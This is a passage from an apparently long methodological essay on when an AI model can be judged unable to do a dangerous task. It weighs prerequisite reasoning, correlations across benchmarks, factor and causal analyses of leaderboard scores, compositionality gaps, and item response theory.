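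C and T should correlate whether C is a prerequisite or other skills can compensate for it. A prerequisite would also leave the upper-left corner (low C, high T) empty, but that corner can be empty simply because the models tested so far have a limited range of other skills. Suppose a task requires a total of 10 points from finding flaws and writing exploits, in any combination. If no existing model scores above 6 for writing exploits, every model that has succeeded must have scored at least 4 for finding flaws. That 4 looks like a prerequisite, but a new model that scores 9 for writing exploits could succeed with only 1 for finding flaws. This is a particular concern when evaluating a new frontier model, which may well exceed the old range on some skill.

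### Knowledge spaces

Necessary condition analysis examines one condition at a time. Knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne began to develop in 1985, originally for assessing what students know, handles whole systems of prerequisites. It describes each person by a knowledge state, which is the set of items, from a given collection, that the person can solve. If some items presuppose others, some sets cannot occur.

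Let item F be finding a flaw by reading the code, R be finding one by feeding the program random inputs until it crashes, and E be exploiting the program. If exploitation always requires F, then no state contains E without F. Doignon and Falmagne call this a surmise relation, because one may surmise from a success on E that the person can also solve F. If exploitation instead requires either F or R, then every possible set of items except {E} is a state. Both {F, E} and {R, E} are states, so neither F nor R is a prerequisite of E, although "F or R" is.

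A diagram with one arrow for each prerequisite cannot represent this case. In any set of states that such a diagram can represent, the items that two states share must also form a state. Here {F, E} and {R, E} share only E, and {E} is not a state. Doignon and Falmagne therefore allow an item to have several alternative sets of prerequisites. Evaluators would need to do the same in any capability graphs they draw for dangerous tasks.

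Their theory assumes that any two states combine into a third, because two students who taught each other could end up with everything that either knew. A strictly conjunctive model breaks this rule. Suppose one item needs only skill a, another only skill b, and a third both. One student can solve only the first item and another only the second, but nobody can solve just those two, because anyone with both skills can also solve the third. Real answers also contain slips and lucky guesses, so applying the theory requires adding probabilities of error.

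A more basic objection here is that a surmise relation lets us infer one capability from another, but doesn't establish that the second depends on the first. Presumably every model that can exploit a server can also name the capital of France, so we can infer that a model knows the capital if it can exploit a server. But a model that lost its knowledge of geography might still be able to break into servers.

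### Needed to perform, or needed to learn

"Prerequisite" has two senses. A prerequisite for performing is a capability that the model must use each time it does the task. A prerequisite for learning is one that it must acquire earlier in training before it can learn the task. The inability argument works only for prerequisites for performing. Many people, for example, learn the notes of the musical stave from a mnemonic and still read music long after they have forgotten it. They must see the notes every time they read, but the mnemonic was at most a prerequisite for learning.

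Educational research usually uses "prerequisite" in the learning sense. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?* (Le and Abel, 2025) defines a prerequisite skill as one that a person must acquire before effectively learning the target skill. If C is a prerequisite of T only in this sense, a model that lacks C may still be able to do T, because it may have used C to learn T and then lost C. Studies of the order in which skills appear during training mainly provide evidence about prerequisites in this sense.

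A capability can be a prerequisite in one of the two senses without being one in the other. In *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft Research and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, generated text for five stages of a school curriculum, from early childhood to about age ten, and trained a small language model of 135 million parameters on it. A version that received the stages in order did better on the later stages than one that received the same text shuffled, but it also forgot part of the earlier ones. Kalyan and colleagues call this counterintuitive, on the grounds that later skills require mastery of the foundations.

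If the foundational skills were prerequisites only for learning later skills, it is not puzzling that the model could lose them once it had learned those later skills. Kalyan and colleagues offer another explanation. In their prerequisite graph, few later skills depend on the ones that suffered most, which were physical development at the youngest stage and digital literacy at the next. On that account, the forgotten skills were mostly not prerequisites in either sense. The forgetting was only partial, and the experiment does not decide between the two explanations.

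### Tools, memory, other routes and degrees

The phrase "by any route open to it" in the definition matters most when a model can work around something it cannot do itself. If a model cannot multiply large numbers but can call a calculator, multiplication is not a prerequisite for tasks that involve large products, though knowing when to use the calculator may be. Similarly, a model that cannot find flaws in programs may still exploit them by using a scanning tool's report. A capability is therefore a prerequisite only relative to a setting, and anyone who claims that a model is unable to do a task has to state which tools, which other models and how much human help they assume. A prerequisite in a sealed test environment may no longer be one when users connect the model to the internet.

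When a model can succeed from memory, whether a capability is a prerequisite depends on how T is defined. A model may reproduce a published exploit for a well-known program without being able to find the flaw. If T is exploiting that program, finding flaws isn't a prerequisite. If T is exploiting programs that nobody has attacked before, the memorised success isn't an instance of T, so it isn't a counterexample. The evaluator should choose the definition that fits the threat. For example, the first definition fits attacks on systems whose owners never installed the fix, where an old exploit still does real damage.

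The routes to a capability that are hardest to foresee are those that people don't take. Before strong chess computers existed, one could reasonably have listed strategic judgement among the prerequisites for grandmaster chess. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching through far more positions than any person could. Strategic judgement was necessary only for the human way of playing well. Philosophers call such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a configuration that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the outcome. Dul, who takes the term from J. L. Mackie, warns against confusing these conditions with ones that the outcome needs whatever the route.

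Much of what people call a prerequisite for T is probably an INUS condition, meaning one necessary part of one sufficient route to T, where other routes exist. If one route goes through C and another through D, an inability claim requires showing that the model lacks both. If there may be further routes that nobody has thought of, a list of missing capabilities can't establish inability by itself, and the evaluator also needs an independent reason to think that the known routes are the only ones.

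Finally, T may need C only to a degree. Both premises must then refer to the same level, so that T needs at least level c of C and M is below c. Anthropic made a claim of this kind with its benchmark for the RNA task. It set the level at the 75th percentile of human participants, and the claim is only as strong as the reasons for that choice. Repeated attempts can make the required level very low. A model that finds a flaw on one attempt in ten, and always exploits what it finds, has a 99.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

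Dul points out that a chain of prerequisites also may not hold when necessity is a matter of degree. If C is necessary for any level of D, and D is necessary for T, then C is necessary for T. But suppose that a model with no skill at C can still reach level 5 of D, that higher levels of D require C, and that T needs only level 5 of D. Then C is necessary for high levels of D, and D is necessary for T, but a model without C can still do T.

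### Lists of prerequisites as hypotheses

Evaluators usually list what a dangerous task requires by considering how a person would do it. Such a list is a hypothesis about the model, and so is a list generated by a machine. Kalyan and colleagues generated theirs by asking a language model, Gemma3-27B-IT, which of more than 1,300 learning objectives from American and British curriculum documents were prerequisites for others. It also rated the strength of each dependency from 1 to 5.

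To check the result, Kalyan and colleagues counted the connections between stages. As expected, far more ran from earlier to later stages than the reverse. They attribute the small fraction that ran backwards to the limits of their method. One backward connection made an English skill from stage 2 a prerequisite for a science skill from stage 1, a year earlier in the curriculum.

That mistake was easy to see because it contradicts the timetable. A false connection from an earlier stage to a later one would have passed the same check, and the count doesn't show how many of those the graph contains. Even a graph with no such errors would describe the order in which schools teach children. The small model that Kalyan and colleagues trained could have learned the same skills in a different order, or got the right answers without some of them.

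Agreement with experts does not settle whether a capability is a prerequisite or a correlate. Le and Abel had 13 language models list the prerequisites of 3,196 skills from ESCO, a European classification of skills and occupations, and scored each list by how closely it matched the meaning of a list derived from ESCO. A perfect score would show that a model can reproduce what experts believe about human workers.

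Kalyan and colleagues suggest using their graph to test whether learning skill A improves skill B. An improvement would show that A helps with B, but a skill can help with B without being necessary for it. To refute the claim that B requires A, one has to find a model that can do B but not A. Failure to find such a model supports the claim only if researchers looked where one was likely to exist.

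## What correlations across many models can show

The thousands of models with published scores are the obvious place to look for one that can do T but not C. People also cite correlations between these scores to argue that one capability needs another, but almost any two tests correlate, including pairs that seem unrelated.

### How strongly benchmark scores correlate

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computed rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database. A rank correlation compares how two benchmarks order the models that took both. The median across 17 benchmarks was 0.73 (the number is 15 in Epoch AI's notes on its method). When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. So a model's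 rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as its rank on a second mathematics benchmark would. If a correlation of this size were a sign that task T needs capability C, most tasks would need most capabilities.

The correlations also depend heavily on which models were tested. Epoch AI required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that a wide range of models helps explain some high correlations between benchmarks on which current models differ. An evaluator who compares a new model with its contemporaries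 can expect a weaker correlation than the published median.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured how much of the correlation comes from model size. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles chosen because no language model at the time beat the average human rater on them. The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It reached 0.93 for two tasks that both involve recalling attributes from a list, and fell to 0.11 for the least similar pair. For each task, Kearns then fitted a curve that predicts the score from the number of parameters n:

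score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

Here c is the score from pure guessing, β is the difficulty of the task, and α is how steeply scores rise with size. Size explained 12 to 52 per cent of the variance, depending on the task. When Kearns correlated the residuals from the curves, the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs had slightly negative correlations.

The remaining 0.48 may overstate or understate how much the skills depend on each other. Parameter count is only one aspect of scale. Models of the same size differ in the amount and quality of their training data and in their fine-tuning, and each of these can raise many scores together. Holding size fixed can also hide a real dependence, as holding the blood chemical fixed did in the drug example. If larger models do better at T because they are better at C, removing the effect of size removes some of the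 evidence for that.

### One factor behind many scores

Factor analysis is the usual way to describe such a table of correlations. It treats each observed score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved quantities, called factors, plus an error specific to the test. With a single factor g, and every variable rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the scores on benchmarks a and b are

x_a = λ_a g + e_a and x_b = λ_b g + e_b

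The weights λ are called loadings. If the errors are independent of g and of each other, the correlation between the two benchmarks is λ_a λ_b. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72, about Epoch AI's median, even though neither skill contributes to the other. Among models with the same g, the correlation would be zero.

Studies of AI models regularly find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for the first principal component of five benchmarks, but from only 19 models. (Principal component analysis is related to factor analysis. It finds the combinations of scores with the most variance and has no separate term for error.) Even in that study, the correlation between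 a programming test and a hard knowledge test was only 0.04.

A factor summarises shared variation, but naming it does not identify its cause, which could be model size. The largest factor in Kearns's first analysis explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks share, and model size explained 47 per cent of the variance in that factor. Kearns regards the factor as largely a stand-in for size. Kearns proposes an alternative model in which size drives the factors and the scores are rescaled to allow for guessing and ceilings. In this model, two factors replace the dominant one, explaining 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But a version with the rescaled scores and no term for size gave almost the same result (41 and 37 per cent), so the rescaling, rather than the treatment of size, seems to have split the factor. This is a reason for caution about any claim that models have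 one general capability, or three.

Release date is another candidate, since newer models tend to be larger and to have better data and training methods. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), release date explained about half the variance in the leading factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, a drop of 14.9 points. The drop was 24.1 points when each base model, rather than each configuration, counted as one case.

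Scores also vary with who developed the model. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public table of open models. A model's contributor explained about 9 per cent of the variance in scores, twice as much as its architecture did. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to unrecorded differences in data, computing power and tuning. Their general factor rose steadily with model size. After they controlled for it, the parts of performance specific to BIG-Bench Hard and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, hardly rose with size.

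Any of these causes could make a dangerous task correlate with a capability it doesn't need. A strong general factor doesn't rule out dependence between skills, because skills that build on one another would also produce high correlations throughout the table.

### State tracking and agent scores

*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a capability that does look like a prerequisite. An AI agent that uses software tools over many steps has to keep track of what its earlier steps have changed. Each main test item gives three people's starting totals, lists three, five or seven changes (gains, losses or transfers), and asks for one person's final total. The model must reply with the number alone and has room for only 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can hardly write down intermediate totals. The 18 models tested got 31.7 per cent of these items right, against 84.9 per cent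 for single-step arithmetic problems.

They compared the results with scores from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call software functions, including over several turns. They used Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is the share of pairs of models that both tests rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. For state tracking it was 0.449, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.042 to 0.836, which runs from almost no relation to a very close one. For single-step arithmetic it was 0.716, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.856. The interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so the results from 18 models don't show which skill is more closely related to the agent scores. Even a clearly higher correlation for arithmetic would not show that agents need arithmetic more than they need to keep track of what they have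 done.

Part of the problem was measurement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 60 main items right because it hit the 16-token limit on every one. With a 512-token limit and the last number in the reply scored as the answer, it got all 60. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 14 correct to 60. When Hou and colleagues left out the four models that hit the limit on most main items, state tracking correlated slightly more strongly with the overall agent score than arithmetic did, although the interval for the difference still included zero. Leaving out only Anthropic's three models removed almost all of the gap between the two correlations. A correlation over so few models can depend on how two or three of them format an answer.

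Even with better measurement, tracking a total unaided would not have been a prerequisite. When Hou and colleagues told the models to write out their steps, accuracy on the same items rose to 88.0 per cent. An agent that can keep notes can get the right total without this skill, and many tasks allow notes.

### Models are not independent cases

A larger sample would narrow such intervals, but the usual formulas assume that each case is an independent draw from a population. Models with a shared lineage are not independent, a problem that Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication.

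Suppose that 100 models are fine-tuned from five base models and that fine-tuning hardly changes their scores. The points on a plot of C against T then form five tight clusters. Two unrelated capabilities show a correlation beyond ±0.2 about one time in twenty across 100 independent models, but across only five, they show one beyond about ±0.88 equally often. Even a correlation of 0.8 in this plot could therefore easily be chance.

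Models also resemble each other across lineages. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University. On Hugging Face, pairs of models agreed on average 42.3 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 12.7 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Helm, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

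Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. The differences between pairs of models are better evidence. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors even after Kim and colleagues controlled for both factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Models from different developers therefore can't safely be counted as independent cases. The most capable models, which matter most for dangerous tasks, may also add the least independent evidence.

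Researchers can allow for some of this when they calculate uncertainty. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 703 pairs of models but resamples the 38 models rather than the pairs, because pairs that share a model are not independent. An evaluator with many fine-tuned models could likewise resample whole lineages. The resulting interval would better reflect the uncertainty, but it would not account for a common cause that affects every lineage.

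### Siblings from one base model

Models fine-tuned from the same base have the same size and original training, so comparing them with one another removes two of the largest common causes. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, used such comparisons to look for causal relations among capabilities. They started with 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, each scored on six benchmarks, and identified the base model of 3,360 of them.

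Jin and colleagues first applied principal component analysis to the whole leaderboard. Three components captured about 97 per cent of the variance, and the first alone captured 76 per cent. They then repeated the analysis separately for the siblings of each of the eight most common bases. For five bases, among them Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the three components spanned almost the same space, with distances of at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 means identical. The other three (Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B) lay between 0.23 and 0.36 away from those five. The way scores vary together therefore depends on the base, and a pattern found across the whole leaderboard may not hold for the siblings of a particular base. Jin and colleagues confirmed this by hiding some scores of the Qwen2.5-14B siblings, which they could reconstruct more accurately from the other siblings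 than from the full leaderboard.

Next they fitted a causal model with three hidden factors, z₁, z₂ and z₃:

z₁ = ε₁

z₂ = w₁₂ z₁ + ε₂

z₃ = w₁₃ z₁ + w₂₃ z₂ + ε₃

Each ε stands for variation among siblings that affects one factor directly. Each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the three factors. The strengths w may differ between bases, but the directions of the arrows and the weights that turn factors into scores must be the same for every base. In this picture, the base model influences every factor, and fine-tuning intervenes on the factors.

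Many different causal graphs would fit data from a single base equally well. Requiring one set of benchmark weights to fit several bases rules out some of these graphs. For each base, the algorithm finds combinations of scores that vary independently among models that share that base. It then searches for the ordering of the factors that comes closest to fitting all the bases together. Jin and colleagues got the best fit with four bases: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They left out the fifth, Qwen2-7B, which seems to deviate from the shared structure. Leaving out a base because it fits badly makes the fit look better than it would have on a set of bases chosen in advance.

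The first factor correlates closely with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as general problem solving. The second correlates with scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The third is almost identical to the score on hard mathematics problems. In the graph, arrows run from general problem solving to instruction following, from instruction following to mathematics, and directly from general problem solving to mathematics.

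Jin and colleagues explain that the data determine each of these factors only up to a mixture with the factors before it, so they chose the mixtures that lined up best with a benchmark. Their choice also affects the arrows between factors. The weights from the first factor to the second are 2.76, 1.52, 2.00 and 1.70 for the four bases. One could subtract twice the first factor from the second, adjust the benchmark weights to match, and fit the scores equally well. The four weights would then be 0.76, −0.48, 0 and −0.30. The new second factor would no longer resemble an instruction-following score, so their choice is sensible. But the claim that general ability raises instruction following in all four bases depends on that choice as well as on the data.

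The method also assumes that all relations are linear, that no two factors influence each other, and that the sources of variation among siblings are close to independent. The last assumption is doubtful for fine-tuning, because a developer who wants a better assistant may well add instruction and mathematics data in the same run. This would raise both scores without either skill helping the other.

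Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval itself to test the causal graph's arrow from instruction following to mathematics. The table gives the scores before and after fine-tuning, in per cent. Gemma-2-9B is not one of the base models in the causal graph.

| Base model | Instruction following before | Instruction following after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
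| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 50 | 23 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 55 | 29 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 63 | 13 | 12 |

They take the results to support the arrow and call the improvement in mathematics substantial. That description fits the instruction-tuned models on the leaderboard, where those built on Qwen2.5-14B average 55 per cent in mathematics, but such models have usually had a good deal of other training too. In the experiment, the two Qwen models gained 5 and 3 points in mathematics, while Llama-3-8B gained nothing, even though its instruction-following score quadrupled. Llama-3-8B then followed instructions better than the original Qwen2.5-7B but was still far behind it in mathematics. At most, instruction following helps somewhat with these mathematics problems in some models. Jin and colleagues suggest that it helps partly by getting the format of the answer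 right, which would make instruction following a requirement of the test more than of mathematics.

They limit their causal conclusions to the four base models. All four date from 2024 and have 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they are older and much smaller than the models whose dangerous capabilities worry evaluators today.

Even if every assumption held, the result would only describe differences among siblings, because each sibling contributes one average per benchmark. An arrow from instruction following to mathematics means that fine-tuning which raises the first tends to raise the second. It doesn't show whether a particular sibling relies on its ability to follow instructions when it solves a problem. A correlation across groups can disappear within them. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), the correlation between a model's confidence and its reliance on its written reasoning was −0.97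 across languages but −0.01 across the items within a language.

### One exception against many joint failures

Comparisons across models are much better at refuting a claim of necessity than at establishing one. The claim that every model needs C to do T is false if even one model does T without C, whatever the correlation among the rest. But any number of models could fail at both without proving the claim, because a common cause would produce the same failures.

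For example, suppose that general ability runs from 0 to 100, and that models acquire C at about 40 and T at about 70, for unrelated reasons. Weak models then have neither, middling models have only C, and strong models have both. No model has T without C, just as if T required C. Testing another thousand models of the same kind wouldn't change that. But a developer might produce a model with T and not C by training a middling model specifically on T, or a strong one on data without C.

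Only models that succeed at T can be exceptions to the claim that T needs C, so models that fail at T add nothing to the count, however many there are. Suppose that, if T did not need C, one in ten of the models that do T would lack C. Then thirty independent models that do T and all have C would be fairly good evidence that T needs C, because this result would otherwise occur only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). If the thirty came from three independent lineages, each of whose members either all had C or all lacked it, the result would occur 73 per cent of the time (0.9³) even if T did not need C. And if scale gives every model C long before T, all thirty would have C whether or not T needs it, so the result would be no evidence of necessity.

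A model that appears to do T without C has to be well measured before it counts as an exception. Showing that the model lacks C takes as much effort at elicitation as showing that a model cannot do T. Someone who took Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 out of 60 at face value, and also saw the model do well as an agent, might conclude that agents do not need to track changes. The success at T must also be genuine, not a memorised answer.

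When these conditions are met, exceptions can be informative. The LessWrong post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* compares people and models on the same tests. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI and close to chance on science questions like those in GPQA, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. If the scores for both people and models are sound, neither skill is a universal prerequisite for the other, even if the two correlate well among models.

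A model that does T without C refutes the claim that every model needs C to do T. The model under evaluation may still need C, because it may lack the other model's way of doing T. An evaluator can still argue that this model cannot do T without C, but has to support that with evidence about this model rather than a general rule.

### Prediction and screening

These correlations can support predictions even when we don't know which capabilities depend on which. If models with low general scores have reliably failed at T, a new model with a low score will probably fail too, whether because it lacks a prerequisite or because of its size. General benchmarks are also cheaper and faster to run than trials with expert testers. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, and Epoch AI provides a fitted curve for each benchmark that converts this number into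 an expected score on that benchmark.

Observational scaling laws extend the idea to new tasks. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or the computing power used to train it. As Kearns describes, Ruan and colleagues in 2024 summarised seven benchmark scores for 77 models in three principal components, which captured about 97 per cent of the variance. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict performance on harder tasks from these components. They fitted the curve to the weaker models only and used it to forecast how the stronger ones would perform, including on tasks where success had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Their forecasts were more accurate than those based on size or computing power alone.

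Kearns ran a similar test on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. For each task, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted the relation to the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the remaining task, and predicted the top 20 per cent. The squared error (on the rescaled scores), averaged over tasks, was 3.56 for predictions from model size, 1.47 for principal components and 1.16 for Kearns's own method. The last two did not differ significantly. Information from other benchmarks clearly helped, but with all three methods the average error was larger for the top scores than for the scores used in fitting. On one task, the error of Kearns's method rose from 1.69 to 5.88. Predicting a new frontier model's scores is usually harder in the same way, because the model lies above the range of the earlier data.

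Predictions that are accurate on average can also be far off for a particular model. They assume that the new model was developed in much the same way as the old ones, and a developer may deliberately do something different. If a company removes virology texts from the training data in the hope of making a model incapable of designing a virus, it is relying on the causal claim that removing the texts will prevent the ability. That claim could be false even if virology knowledge and the ability to design a virus were perfectly correlated among ordinary models. Someone who fine-tunes a weak model on the dangerous task may make it better at that task than its general scores would predict, since those scores may barely change.

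None of this is a serious objection to using predicted scores to decide what to test first. An evaluator who can afford expert trials for only five models can reasonably choose the five with the highest predicted scores on T, add any that stand out on a related skill, and revise the list as results come in. Skipping a model's trial because its predicted score is low is riskier, since nobody will then find out if the prediction was wrong.

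## Dependence between test items within one model

To find out whether a particular model needs capability C for task T, an evaluator can pair each composite item with its component item, such as exploiting a program and finding its flaw, and have the model attempt the two separately. The evaluator then compares how often it passes the composite when it passed the component with how often it does so when it failed the component. An invented model might get these results on 100 pairs:

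| | Passes composite | Fails composite | Composite pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes component | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Fails component | 2 | 38 | 5% |

The model's size, training data and general ability are the same in both rows, so they don't explain the difference between 67 and 5 per cent.

The top row shows that the component is often not enough for the composite, since the model fails 20 composites even though it can do the component. The bottom row bears on necessity, because a model that needs the component should never pass a composite without it. The two composites it does pass without the component might be lucky guesses, marking errors, memorised answers or signs of another route. With only two, the evaluator can read what the model did in each.

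### The compositionality gap

Most published work with paired items concerns the top row. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that took two steps of recall, or "hops". The models often failed these questions even when they could answer both hops separately, which Press and colleagues called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the finding for newer models on a larger set of tasks. It defines the gap as the share of all examples in which a model gets both hops right and the composite wrong. Other researchers divide by the number of examples with both hops right, which gives a higher figure. If a model gets both hops right in 80 of 100 examples and fails the composite in 40 of those 80, the gap is 40 per cent by the first definition and 50 per cent by the second.

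*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives a small example, using 20 chains such as Mona Lisa, Leonardo, Italy. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered every first hop and every second hop correctly, but only 12 of the 20 composed questions (14 when the researchers reworded them). The three models in the study usually failed by giving the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

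The size of the gap varies a great deal. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, kept only two-hop questions for which the model had answered both hops correctly. Llama-3.2-3B still failed 78.4 per cent of the combined questions, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B failed 60.3 per cent. Some of their datasets use deliberately unusual combinations, such as doubling an artist's year of birth, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary questions. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), success on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" also stayed low in most settings, even when the model knew who the friend was and when the friend was born. By contrast, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failures of this kind in at most 18 per cent of cases.

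Not all of these failures show that the model cannot combine steps. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) covers mathematics problems that researchers had broken into steps. Models solved every step but failed the whole problem in 33 to 48 per cent of problem families, depending on the model. A review by GPT-5.5 attributed 22 to 29 per cent of these cases to the automatic marking, which sometimes could not read a correct answer or compared it with a faulty reference answer. Excluding these cases leaves 24 to 37 per cent of families. In some of the remaining cases, the list of steps omitted one that the problem needed, so the model might have lacked that step even though it passed every component item.

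Small error rates on single steps also compound over a whole problem. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) gave a model the original question, the earlier steps and the next sub-question, and the model typically got 80 to 90 per cent of single steps right. The paper concludes that inability to do individual steps does not explain many of the failures on whole problems. But if a model gets each step right 85 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete all the steps of a five-step problem only 44 per cent of the time. Some of the failures on whole problems could therefore come from occasional errors on single steps.

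A composite item is also usually longer than its component, and length alone may lower accuracy. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined unrelated tasks in one prompt, using only tasks that the model had solved in three out of three separate attempts. With ten science questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, although no question depended on another. Part of this drop may come from how the questions were selected. A question that a model answers correctly nine times in ten has a 73 per cent chance of passing all three attempts, but the model would still miss it one time in ten when asked it alone.

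*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a theoretical argument that even perfect accuracy on single-step tasks cannot rule out failure on longer ones, because a longer task can put the model in situations the single-step tasks never covered.

This is a good reason not to infer that a model can do T just because it has the parts. An inability claim needs evidence about composites whose component the model fails, and studies of the gap provide little of it. Researchers who want to isolate failures of combination, such as Lu and colleagues, exclude those pairs because missing knowledge could explain a failure on them. Their raw results would often be enough to fill in the bottom row of the table.

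### Why general ability does not link one model's items

Scores on C and T rise together across models, so one might expect a single model's passes on the two kinds of item to go together as well. Item response theory, the part of test theory that deals with a particular person's chance of passing a particular item, gives a reason why they need not. In a common version, the chance that model m passes item i is

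P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a_i θ_m − b_i))

Here θ_m is the model's ability, b_i is the item's difficulty, and a_i is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The theory also assumes local independence, which means that among models of the same ability, passing one item does not change the chance of passing another.

Let X be the result on a component item and Y the result on a composite item, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let p_X(θ) and p_Y(θ) be the chances of passing them at ability θ. Local independence means that

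P(X = 1 and Y = 1 | θ) = p_X(θ) p_Y(θ), so Cov(X, Y | θ) = 0

Over a population of models with different abilities, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(X, Y) = average of Cov(X, Y | θ) + Cov(p_X(θ), p_Y(θ))

The first part is zero. The second is positive, because both chances rise with ability, and it is large if the models differ a lot. Differences in ability thus produce the whole correlation. Within one model, θ is a constant, and a constant has no covariance with anything, so the second part disappears too. However much of the variation between models a general factor explains, it predicts no relation between X and Y inside any of them. (The three invented models with a correlation of 1 across them and 0 within each fit this pattern.)

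A correlation between items across many models may have no bearing on a single model. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that models' results on different prompts from the same benchmark were related more closely than chance would predict. But they compared each pair of prompts using the results of 8 to 14 models on both. A single model has only one result per prompt, so this method cannot show how two prompts are related within one model.

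Local independence is an assumption, and it may be false. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, lists it among the ways of defining a latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from scores because they can't observe it directly. On that definition, the zero covariance is part of what "ability" means, not a finding about how anyone solves the items. *Local Independence and Latent Class Analysis* explains that in the Rasch model, the version in which a_i is the same for all items, the assumption holds for each person, not for the group. If exploiting program 7 requires finding its flaw, then among equally able models, those that can find the flaw will exploit the program more often than those that cannot, which would violate local independence. The general factor doesn't show whether this happens, so evaluators need paired items.

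Psychologists reached a similar conclusion about people. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that a latent variable such as ability may cause differences in test scores between people. But they argue that in models of these differences, the causal relation does not apply to the individual, and that causal conclusions about an individual require a measurement model that includes the processes within that person. Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within each subject. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with clearly spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. For paired items, the dispute hardly matters, because general ability is constant within the tested model whether or not it causes that model's successes.

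### Item difficulty

Comparisons within one model still leave item difficulty as a confounder, as in the earlier example of the long and obscure program. To see how much it can matter, let p_Xi and p_Yi be the model's chances of passing the component and the composite in pair i. Over all of its pairs,

covariance = average covariance within a pair + covariance of p_Xi and p_Yi across pairs

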